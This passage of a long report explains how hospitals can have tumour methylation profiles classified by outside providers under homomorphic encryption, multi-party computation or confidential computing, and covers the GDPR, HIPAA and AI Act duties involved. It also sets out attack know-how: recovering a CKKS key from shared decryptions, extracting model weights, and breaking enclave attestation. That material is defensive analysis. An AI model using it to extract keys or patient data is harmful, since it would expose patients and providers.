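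A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, each comparing one methylation level with a cutoff. Suppose the first question is whether site 12 is above 0.6. If yes, the tree votes for class A. If no, it asks whether site 40 is above 0.3, and votes for B if so and C otherwise. Write b₁ and b₂ for the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The whole tree then becomes one formula:

$$b_1 A + (1-b_1)\left(b_2 B + (1-b_2)\,C\right)$$

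With b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, everything cancels except B. The formula needs only additions and multiplications, so a server can evaluate it on encrypted answers. The procedure is:

1. The hospital turns each of the 900 methylation levels into a whole number, encrypts it with its own key and sends it.
2. For every question in every tree, the hospital and the provider jointly compare the encrypted level with the provider's cutoff. The provider ends up with an encrypted yes or no that only the hospital could decrypt, and the hospital doesn't learn the answer either. They go through the questions of all the trees in shuffled order, so the hospital can't tell which question belongs to which tree.
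3. The provider now needs to multiply these answers, which requires a different encryption scheme. It flips each encrypted answer at random and sends it to the hospital. The hospital decrypts what looks to it like a coin toss, encrypts it again under the new scheme and sends it back. The provider then undoes its own flips, still without reading anything.
4. The provider evaluates each tree's formula. For each tree it gets an encrypted list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the class the tree voted for and 0 for the rest.
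5. The hospital receives either every tree's vote or only the winning class.

For every tree's vote, the provider shuffles the encrypted lists and sends them, and the hospital decrypts them and counts.

Returning only the winning class takes more work. The provider adds up the encrypted lists to get an encrypted vote count for each class, and somebody then has to find the largest count. With the method used for this, whoever holds the encrypted counts learns the answer, so the provider must first give them to the hospital in a form that the hospital can't read. To do this, the provider adds a random number to each count. If a class has 31 votes and the random number is 5,000, the hospital decrypts 5,031 and can't work out the real count. The hospital encrypts 5,031 with the provider's key, then subtracts the 5,000 using an encrypted copy that the provider sent. It now holds a count that only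 the provider could decrypt. The two then compare the encrypted counts until the hospital learns which class won.

### What the two settings give away

In both settings the provider learns neither the profile nor the result, and the hospital learns how many trees the forest has and how many questions they contain in total. The settings differ in what else the hospital gets.

A hospital that receives only the winning class has no scores to weigh, as with any label-only result. If it receives every tree's vote, it can work out the vote shares, but calibrating them would require the provider to share the calibration model or run it under encryption too. Backes and colleagues note that the full votes reveal more about the forest. The votes also give membership inference attacks more information, which weakens protection for the patients in the training data.

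Encryption also weakens a provider's defences against such attacks. The provider can still count the requests from each account, but it can't see that someone is submitting altered copies of one profile.

The hospital also has to do some work that the provider's software normally does. It must prepare the raw files and check their quality before encrypting them, and produce the chromosome plot.

### How fast and how accurate it was

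The usual random forest of 1,000 trees classified 98.3% of tumours correctly. Backes and colleagues found that 50 trees reached 97.6% with about a twentieth of the computation. A classification with 50 trees took less than an hour, including the time to exchange about 0.67 gigabytes between a rented server in Frankfurt and their own machine. Returning every vote was about two minutes faster than returning only the winning class. An hour is tolerable because a laboratory needs at least a day to analyse a sample.

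Encryption did not change the accuracy, because the encrypted version uses the same trees and keeps all eight decimals of each methylation level. The accuracy figures come from testing each tree on training cases that were not used to build it, and the timings come from only two tumour samples.

The scheme would need more work before it could replace the Heidelberg website. A forest that separates 184 subclasses needs more and larger trees than one that separates nine, and the computing time grows roughly in line with the number of trees. The fully homomorphic part also had only 80 bits of security, so an attacker would need about 2⁸⁰ steps to break it. Newer designs aim for 128 bits, or roughly 280 trillion times as many steps. The program used a single processor core, though, and running the trees in parallel could reduce the computing time.

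### Whole neural networks under encryption

Neural networks are harder to run on encrypted data than trees. They mostly multiply and add, but between layers they also apply other functions, such as setting negative numbers to zero. A server that works on encrypted data has to approximate these functions with long chains of multiplications. Encryption slows even simple classifiers. In *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), encrypted classification was about as accurate as unencrypted classification but about 1,000 times slower.

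Galanopoulos and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to run a complete network, the 100-million-parameter DNAGPT, on encrypted data. The task was to decide whether one stretch of 600 DNA letters contained a particular genetic signal. When the server did all the computation, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so they split the work. The server did the additions and multiplications on encrypted data. For each function that was hard to compute under encryption, the data owner decrypted the values, computed the function exactly and returned the encrypted result.

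The encrypted run took 6,683 seconds (1.86 hours) on one graphics processor. It gave the same label as an ordinary run, and its final score differed by about one part in 100 million. But this was one run on one input, and a single program simulated both parties, so the time excludes network communication. The data owner had to step in more than 10,000 times. Encryption also began only after the program had looked up the DNA letters in the model's table of numbers, so a real service would need a private way to do that lookup.

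The split protects the patient but exposes the model, because the data owner sees the values between layers and can use ordinary regression to work out the weights one layer at a time. Galanopoulos and colleagues say they don't claim to keep the model confidential.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, accept this from the start, and their method is much faster. It is for a model whose weights are already public but which is too big for the hospital's machines. The hospital keeps about 4% of a 15-billion-parameter model and sends the rest of the multiplication, encrypted, to rented servers. Processing 1,024 tokens (short pieces of DNA) took 6.85 seconds, or 5.03 with more compact weights, against 1.33 without protection. The 6.85-second version sent 8.94 megabytes per token, about 9 gigabytes in all. The test ran on one pair of graphics processors. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would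 take more than a minute to carry that much data, though Yang and Liu describe ways to compress it.

Yang and Liu also measured what the encryption prevented. A server that received unencrypted values from inside the model recovered 99.8% of the DNA tokens at the first layer and between 42% and 74% at deeper layers. With encryption, it did no better than always guessing the most common token. When they deliberately broke the encryption by reusing a secret, recovery rose to 98.8%, which is good evidence that the encryption was what had prevented it.

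Even then, the servers could learn something about the DNA. This kind of model sends each token to two of eight "experts" in each layer, and the servers can count how many tokens each expert receives. Those counts alone were enough to identify which of 16 organisms the DNA came from 55% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Padding the counts to equal sizes reduced this to 9%. The tests used only bacterial DNA, so they provide little evidence about how well anyone could distinguish two patients.

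### Encrypting only the last stage

Some designs are far faster because they encrypt very little. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) runs almost the whole network on a trusted machine near the user, such as a hospital gateway. This machine reduces an image to 512 or 768 numbers and encrypts them, and the cloud computes only the last layer. On everyday images such as digits and landmarks, a result took between 57 and 185 milliseconds, and accuracy was the same as without encryption.

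These figures can't be compared with the 1.86 hours, because nearly all the work happens before anything is encrypted. The trusted machine has access to the image, the 512 numbers and the final scores. If the hospital runs that machine, patients are well protected, but the hospital already holds almost the whole model. Nguyen and colleagues also allow for a machine run by a telephone company, which would then have access to all of this data.

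The design barely protects the model's last layer either. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, so there are 513 unknowns per class. The trusted machine knows the 512 numbers and the decrypted scores for every image, so it can solve for the unknowns after 513 sufficiently different images. A hospital offered such a product might reasonably ask why it can't run the last layer too.

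Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI*, tried a similar design on 3,311 images of lung tissue. Each hospital reduced an image to 768 numbers and encrypted them. Working on encrypted data raised the time to classify an image from 1.8 to 66 milliseconds and lowered accuracy from 96.12% to 90.02%. They blame the small errors that the encryption scheme introduces, but PRICE used the same scheme, CKKS, and lost no accuracy. A likelier cause is the crude formula their server used to approximate the final conversion of raw scores to probabilities. The server didn't need to do this, since the hospital could have decrypted the raw scores and converted them itself.

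The hospital needs to check what it sends unencrypted. The short lists of numbers that networks compute can look anonymous, but Yang and Liu's attack recovered DNA from such lists, and *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) examines the same danger for institutions that share them in place of the DNA. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) proposes encrypting only the sensitive region of an image. That may work for a photograph with a face in one corner, but it is much harder to tell which regions of a scan or tissue slide are safe to show, because even ordinary tissue carries signs of the patient's sex and race.

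### Two ways the encryption can fail

CKKS works with approximate decimals, which can expose the secret key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees a decrypted result in full precision, along with its encrypted version, can work out the key.

A toy example shows how sharing a decrypted result can reveal the key. The key is 7, and all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000. To encrypt 40, the hospital picks a random number (123) and a small error (1), then computes 40 + 1 − 123 × 7 = −820, which wraps round to 180. The provider sees 123 and 180. To decrypt, the hospital computes 180 + 123 × 7 and gets 41 after wrapping round, which is close enough to 40. If the hospital tells the provider that the result is 41, the provider can subtract 180 to get −139, which wraps round to 861, and divide by 123 to get the key.

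Exact schemes remove the error when they decrypt, so the hospital would report 40. The provider would then get 860, which is no longer a multiple of the key. Nobody knows how to recover the key from such a result when there are thousands of unknowns instead of one. With CKKS, the hospital can protect the key by adding random noise, much larger than the original error, to any decrypted value before sharing it.

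A hospital could easily make this mistake by returning scores for billing or quality monitoring, or by pasting one into a support request. Galanopoulos and colleagues avoid its most obvious form because the data owner in their system returns only freshly encrypted values. But the server chooses what the data owner decrypts, and they add no protective noise, leaving the question of how much would be safe to future work.

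The other failure is an assumption in the security proofs. Backes and colleagues prove their scheme secure against an "honest-but-curious" provider, one that follows every step correctly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. They argue that healthcare institutions can be expected to follow the protocol. This is reasonable for a company with contracts and a reputation, but much less so for an intruder who has taken over the company's server, and intruders are one of the main reasons to encrypt. An intruder could send malformed messages and learn from how the hospital's software reacts. Galanopoulos and colleagues also exclude dishonest servers, as do Yang and Liu.

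Encryption also doesn't let the hospital verify which model the provider ran. The provider could substitute an older version, or one that secretly encodes the patient's race in the scores, and then read that information if the hospital ever sends the scores back. As a check, the hospital can mix in samples whose diagnosis it already knows, and the provider can't pick them out because the files are encrypted. This can catch a wrong model, but it can't detect information hidden in the scores.

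### Splitting the data among several parties

Secure multi-party computation avoids relying on one party's good behaviour by dividing the data. If the arithmetic wraps round at 100, a hospital can hide the number 7 by picking two random numbers, 62 and 81, and adding a third, 64, to bring the total to 207, which wraps round to 7. It sends one number to each of three parties, and even two of them together have only random numbers. If the hospital splits 5 into 30, 90 and 85 in the same way, each party can add its two numbers, giving 92, 71 and 49 after wrapping round. These total 212, which wraps round to 12, the sum of 7 and 5, and none of the parties has seen either number.

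Multiplying and comparing require the parties to exchange messages, so the network usually sets the speed. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) shows how much the cost depends on what has to stay secret. The task was to predict whether a drug binds to a protein:

| What stays secret | Method of comparison | Rounds of messages | Megabytes sent by each server per sample |
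|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, protein and model | Older | 1,727 | 481 |
| Drug, protein and model | Newer | 90 | 41.5 |
| Drug only | Older | 1,549 | 13.2 |
| Drug only | Newer | 37 | 0.505 |

If each round takes 20 milliseconds, 1,727 rounds take about 35 seconds and 37 take less than one second. The saving in the last row also comes partly from using a model designed for the purpose and partly from making the model public. But a hospital could run a public model of modest size on site.

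*Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2020) presents PriMIA, a system that classifies children's chest X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. The hospital splits the X-ray, the model's owner splits the model, and only the hospital can read the predicted label. PriMIA's newer protocol cut the delay by 35% to 47% compared with an earlier one, depending on the network.

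*Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a later system in which three computing parties estimated the share of cancerous cells in blood from leukaemia patients. On 42 test inputs, the average error was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 without privacy protection. Training a model of this kind on another dataset took about 20 minutes on a fast network and 45 minutes when the researchers cut the bandwidth to a fifth. The hospitals could go offline after supplying fragments of their data.

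This protection fails if the parties combine their fragments. Patients get almost no protection if the provider runs all three servers or rents them through one cloud account. The hospital should ask who owns and administers each server, and ideally run one itself.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the easiest of the encrypted options to adopt because it needs no new mathematics and no redesign of the model. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who inspects the machine sees scrambled data. Before sending anything, the hospital asks the chip for a signed statement of which program is running, a step called remote attestation.

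The statement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the provider wrote it, it could include a line that copies every result to the provider's own database. Confidential computing therefore protects well against the cloud company, which has no control over the program. It protects against the provider only if the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, has read the code and checks that the chip is running that exact version.

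The slowdown is small, though the measurements vary with the hardware and the settings, and they all concern language models:

- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an NVIDIA H100 processor handled 4% to 8% less work in protected mode.
- On the same type of processor, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found responses about 21% slower with one model and up to 30% slower with another.
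- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, lost only 1% to 3% on a newer processor after careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure.

A tumour classifier that runs on a laptop would hardly notice any of these.

Protected hardware does better on speed than on security. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes one of three physical attacks on it that researchers published in 2025. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the two earlier attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while this one also works on the newest. All three require physical access to the machine, which rules out most intruders but not the operator, whom the technology is supposed to keep out. A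 hospital is therefore safer if the provider runs its program in a large cloud company's data centre, where the provider's staff can't reach the hardware, than on a server in the provider's office.

Keeping attackers physically away from the machine no longer guarantees safety either. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD processors, and *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers it and a second attack. A malicious cloud operator could read and change protected memory and forge the signed statement. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another physical attack, which affects Intel and AMD machines and can forge the statement on Intel's.

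An attacker can also exploit the statement without forging it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research on this weakness led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Because the statement covers a machine's software but not its location, an attacker can let the hospital check a genuine machine and then divert the hospital's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none of them prevented this.

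Some of these problems may remain, since neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind the newest of the 2025 attacks, according to SC Media. Confidential computing still stops a curious administrator and makes bulk theft much harder, so it is worth having when the provider would otherwise see everything. But a newly published attack can suddenly remove that protection, so a hospital should ask which processors the provider uses, which known attacks affect them and how quickly the provider installs fixes.

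### A network that reads encrypted scans

*Privacy-Preserving AI for Encrypted Medical Imaging* (Al Siam and Shohan, 2025) appears to improve on all of these methods. It describes a neural network that diagnoses scans encrypted with AES, the standard method for protecting files, with no special mathematics and little delay. On chest X-rays, the paper reports an AUC of 0.894 for encrypted images and 0.921 for ordinary ones. On lung CT scans, the figures are 0.911 and 0.936.

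If this were true of properly encrypted images, AES would be broken, which would matter far beyond medicine. The mode they name, CBC, cuts a file into 16-byte blocks and mixes each block with the encrypted form of the previous one before encrypting it. It starts from a random value, which they say is different for every image. Encrypting the same X-ray twice therefore gives two unrelated strings, and changing one pixel scrambles everything after it. Without the key, the output can't be distinguished from random noise, so a network trained on it should get an AUC of about 0.5. They also compress the image first, which leaves even less structure to find.

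The researchers acknowledge in their list of limitations that they simulated the encryption and that the network "does not perform computation on true ciphertext". Elsewhere they describe its input as "encrypted or partially masked images". Most likely, the network received altered images that still contained visible signs of disease, in which case a person or another network could probably read them too. The privacy test correctly shows that AES output looks nothing like the original scan, but the network could not have achieved those AUCs on AES output, so the test doesn't show that the images it received were private.

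Yang and Liu's experiment shows how to test such a claim. They trained the same attack on unencrypted data, properly encrypted data and data with deliberately broken encryption, and it failed only on the properly encrypted data. A hospital can ask a provider for a similar comparison or, more simply, ask who holds the key while the model is running. If the provider holds it, the provider can read the scan. If only the hospital holds it, the model can't make a diagnosis from the scan unless the provider uses homomorphic encryption or a similar technique.

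## Meeting the law when another company runs the model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) are the two laws that matter most when a hospital sends a patient's data to an outside provider. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles information about people. HIPAA covers only health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. A diagnosis therefore loses its HIPAA protection when it reaches an organisation outside that list.

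### Whether the result counts as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health, including the care they receive, and reveal something about their health status. The label, the scores and the request for the test all fit this definition. The methylation profile is probably also genetic data, because Article 4(13) covers both inherited and acquired genetic characteristics.

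Article 9 forbids using either kind of data unless an exception applies. A hospital usually relies on the exception for medical diagnosis and treatment by people under a duty of secrecy, so data protection law doesn't require it to get consent before having a sample classified. The hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a public hospital's duty to provide care. The diagnosis exception doesn't cover using the data to improve the provider's product.

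Article 9 of the GDPR also covers facts that somebody could deduce from other data. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing a partner's name falls under Article 9 because it can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Two years later, in case C-21/23, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer may be buying for somebody else.

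After these rulings, it is hard to argue that a list of scores is less sensitive than the label. The malignancy coefficient for astrocytoma is a deduction of this kind, as is guessing from a laboratory's order for a TP53 test that it has just received an SHH label. The Court has not settled how likely a deduction must be to count. For example, the brother of a child with SHH medulloblastoma has roughly a 3% chance of carrying the mutation, and nobody knows whether a court would treat the child's label as health data about him.

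HIPAA's equivalent is "protected health information". This is information that a covered organisation or its contractor holds about a person's health, care or payment for care, and that identifies the person or reasonably could. It expressly includes genetic information. HIPAA does not regulate what an outsider deduces from protected health information.

### What the provider is

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is a controller, and a provider that runs a locked classifier on the hospital's instructions is a processor. A cloud company that rents servers to the provider is a sub-processor. A laboratory that receives tissue and issues its own medical opinion is usually a controller too.

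HIPAA calls the hospital a covered entity and the provider a business associate. Both laws require a contract, but the two contracts give the hospital different powers:

| Subject | GDPR processor contract (Article 28) | HIPAA business associate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | Only on the hospital's documented instructions | Only as the agreement or the law allows |
| Other companies | The hospital must authorise them, or at least be able to object | They must accept the same restrictions, but the hospital has no veto |
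| End of the service | Delete or return everything, as the hospital chooses | Return or destroy if feasible, otherwise keep protecting it |
| Data breach | Tell the hospital without undue delay; the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator | Tell the hospital within 60 days at the latest |
| Inspection | The hospital may audit the provider | The US health department may inspect the provider's records |

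A US hospital that wants a veto or the right to inspect has to negotiate for it. Neither law sets the number of days a provider may keep files while the service is running, so hospitals in both systems should write one into the contract.

A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, under Article 28(10). This matters when users of the Heidelberg research platform share uploads for development. The provider then needs its own legal basis and its own exception from Article 9, such as the patient's explicit consent or a national law on research. A laboratory doesn't give the patient's consent by accepting the platform's licence.

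US law has a treatment exception that lets a hospital laboratory send a patient's sample to a reference laboratory for diagnosis without a business associate agreement, because the reference laboratory is also a healthcare provider. The exception would probably cover an institution like JAX, which extracts the DNA and reports a result. It is much less likely to cover a software company that only runs files through a classifier, so a hospital should sign an agreement with such a company.

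#### A provider that cannot read the data

In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued guidance on cloud computing that answers whether a company is still a business associate if homomorphic encryption or a similar method keeps it from reading the data it handles. The guidance applies to cloud services providers (CSPs) that store encrypted data when only the customer has the key, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as "no-view services". Another law firm, Mintz (2016), quotes HHS as saying that "Lacking an encryption key does not exempt a CSP from business associate status".

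The department reasons that encryption hides data but doesn't keep them intact or available. A provider without the key can still lose the files, let malicious software corrupt them or go offline when a surgeon needs the result. The provider therefore has to protect the systems and report incidents. Hunton, also a law firm, says the agreement must include the permitted uses of the data and the safeguards that HIPAA's Security Rule requires.

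According to JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, the department reminded readers of a hospital system that had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without the required agreement. That system, Oregon Health & Science University, paid $2.7 million in a settlement that also covered stolen devices.

The guidance is about storage, but its reasoning easily applies to a server that computes on encrypted profiles. It applies less well to multi-party computation, because each party holds only a fragment of the data. A cautious hospital would still sign an agreement with each party.

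### Whether removing the name helps

Data can legally qualify as de-identified under HIPAA in two ways. Data that qualify are outside HIPAA, and the 2016 guidance confirms that a cloud company holding only such data is not a business associate.

The "safe harbor" route requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates, small geographical areas and record numbers. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. Under the other route, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, and documents the reasons. Under either route, the hospital may attach a code to recognise its patient later. The code must not derive from information about the patient, so the hospital can use a random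 code but not a scrambled hospital number.

A raw methylation file is hard to de-identify under safe harbor. Scanners normally write the date and time of the scan into the file, and the department counts the date of a laboratory test as an identifier. A laboratory could remove the date if the provider's software accepts the altered file. The genetic content is harder to handle. DNA isn't one of the 18 listed identifiers, but the last item on the list covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include the variants that the chip reads. Expert determination is safer because the expert has to consider whether the provider could obtain named genomes to match against the file.

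A hospital should also check whether its agreement lets the provider de-identify the data. A business associate may do this only with the hospital's permission, but once the data is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer limits what the business associate does with it, including training the next classifier.

#### Coded data in EU law

The GDPR calls data "pseudonymised" if someone can link it to a person only with extra information held separately, such as the key to a code. Until recently, many regulators treated such data as personal for everyone who received it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took this view in draft guidelines of January 2025.

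The Court of Justice took a different view in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank for comments. The blog datenschutz notizen explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes and kept the only means of linking the codes back to them. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the SRB then sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which it had not named to the shareholders as a recipient.

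According to Inside Privacy's summary, the Court held that whether coded data are personal for the recipient depends on the circumstances, particularly whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. Deloitte might therefore have held no personal data. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on the sender's viewpoint when it collects the data. The SRB had the key, so the comments were personal data for the SRB, and it should have told the shareholders that Deloitte would receive their comments.

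The case concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the reasoning carries over to hospitals. A hospital that sends coded profiles to an outside company must tell patients that this company, or at least a company of its kind, will receive them, even if the company could never work out who the patients are.

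It is less clear whether a tumour classification service is in Deloitte's position. Unlike a written comment about a bank, a methylation profile can identify the person it came from, but only if the provider has a named genome to compare it with. Under the Court's earlier case law, identification is not reasonably likely if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A contract that bans identifying patients and linking files helps the provider argue this. The argument would be weak for a provider that also runs a genealogy database, or that receives both tumour profiles and named blood samples from the same hospital.

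Whether a profile is personal data can also change over time. If the provider passes the profile to somebody who can identify the patient, it is personal data in that person's hands. A prudent provider will therefore treat every profile as personal data and rely on the ruling only as a fallback.

#### The proposal to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the change to Article 4(1), data would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

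Member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents them, wants to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. It also supports letting developers use sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards. This might eventually help providers that want to learn from uploads. White reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, which the campaign group noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026), so agreement may take a while. Until then, the existing GDPR applies as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case.

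### Whether the trained model is personal data

A model's scores can sometimes reveal who was in the training data, even though its parameters are not a list of patients. The European Data Protection Board addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and asked national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is.

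A model counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about training patients directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both tests take account of all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to document:

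- which data they chose and how they reduced or removed identifying details;
- how they trained the model, including any use of differential privacy;
- how the model held up against known attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction of training records;
- who can reach the model, since a model open to the public needs tougher testing than one for a company's own staff.

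The Board gave no number for "insignificant". In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) connect the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard with the share of training records that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. They also show how to estimate this share from the model's errors on training and new data, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points across ten kinds of image network. The estimate takes little computation and can serve as evidence in a developer's file. But the study used everyday images, and a figure for the whole model can hide the few patients most at risk.

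Highly exposed patients are the main obstacle to calling a medical model anonymous. If all the training patients had cancer, the fact that someone was in the training data is itself health data. A developer who finds that 40 of 12,000 patients are highly exposed would struggle to describe the risk as insignificant. The developer's best counterargument is that an attacker must already have the patient's record. A model trained with a strong per-patient privacy guarantee has a much better claim to be anonymous. EpiDiP's shared plot has a weak claim because it depends on a stored collection of patients' profiles.

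If a hospital installs the model on site and the model contains personal data, the hospital takes on duties towards the patients whose data was used to train it, and the Board expects it to check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, and unlawful training doesn't affect the hospital. The Board's opinion leaves out several subjects, including the Article 9 rules on sensitive data, so it is an incomplete guide for medical models.

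HIPAA has no comparable test. Its de-identification rules apply to data sets, so a US developer would have to apply them to a model by analogy.

### Assessing the risk before starting

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, and it names large-scale use of health data as an example. The hospital must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the regulator before processing starts. As evidence, it can use the provider's audit of which training patients are exposed and the provider's answers about logs and staff access. The hospital should review the assessment with each new version of the classifier.

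A hospital that acts on scores automatically may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions about people, especially those that use health data. In case C-634/21 (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily. The rule does not apply when a pathologist weighs the score against the microscope findings, but it might apply to software that files a diagnosis whenever a score passes 0.9.

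HIPAA's Security Rule requires US hospitals to carry out a risk analysis. The rule is more than 20 years old and still lets a hospital go without encryption if it documents why encryption is not reasonable and uses an equivalent safeguard where it can. At the end of 2024, HHS proposed an update that would make encryption mandatory with few exceptions and require business associates to verify their safeguards every year.

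According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), HHS moved the update to the HIPAA security rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and the new date of July 2027 is a projection that could change again. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the update, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticises this on behalf of companies that make health record software. A hospital can avoid the gap by naming the standard in its own contracts.

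### Sending data abroad

Personal data may move freely from the EU to a country whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. The Commission has approved Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so an EU hospital can use EpiDiP in Basel without extra paperwork for the transfer. Its decision for the US covers only organisations that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Non-profit research institutes and government agencies generally can't join, which would rule out a transfer on this basis to the National Cancer Institute's Methylscape. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

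For other destinations, the hospital normally signs the Commission's standard contract clauses. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling of 2020, it must also check whether the destination's laws, such as those on surveillance, would stop the clauses from protecting the data. In its recommendations, the European Data Protection Board favours methods that keep data unreadable. It accepts encryption when the key stays in Europe, and computation split between parties in different countries whose authorities could not combine the fragments. It found no effective technical safeguard for a cloud service that needs to read the data, as an ordinary tumour classification service does, in a country whose authorities have excessive access.

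Some countries go further. Since July 2024, section 393 of Germany's Social Code Book V has restricted cloud services for health data. It applies to doctors, hospitals and other providers in the public health insurance system, to the insurers and to their processors. The data may be processed only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a state with equal status or in a country with an adequacy decision. The organisation that processes them must have an establishment in Germany and an audit report under C5, the cloud security criteria of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, or an accepted equivalent. Since July 2025 the report must show that the controls worked over a period of time, not just that they existed on one day. The standard contract clauses don't replace these requirements.

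HIPAA lets a hospital store and process data abroad if it has a business associate agreement. The 2016 cloud guidance says the risk analysis should cover the data's location, since US authorities may find it harder to enforce protections overseas.

Since April 2025, a separate Department of Justice rule has barred American organisations from giving companies in China, Russia and several other countries access to epigenomic data, which include methylation profiles, on more than 1,000 Americans within a year. The ban applies even if the data are encrypted or stripped of names. The rule doesn't cover routine clinical measurements for an individual's care, but a reading from a chip that measures hundreds of thousands of positions may not count as one.

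### Device and data-sharing rules that apply later

The EU's AI Act will treat many diagnostic classifiers as high-risk because EU law on diagnostic devices requires an outside body to certify them. Tests for diagnosing cancer, for example, need this certification. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include good management of training data, human oversight and automatic logging. The hospital must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A provider's promise to keep nothing therefore needs an exception for logs, though a log can record that a test took place without storing the patient's file.

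These duties do not apply yet, because a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as the law firm Cooley explains. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation doesn't define "substantial". A new version of the Heidelberg classifier with dozens of extra subclasses might count as a substantial change.

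Medical devices may yet be exempted from most of these rules. The EU is also revising its device laws, and TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules.

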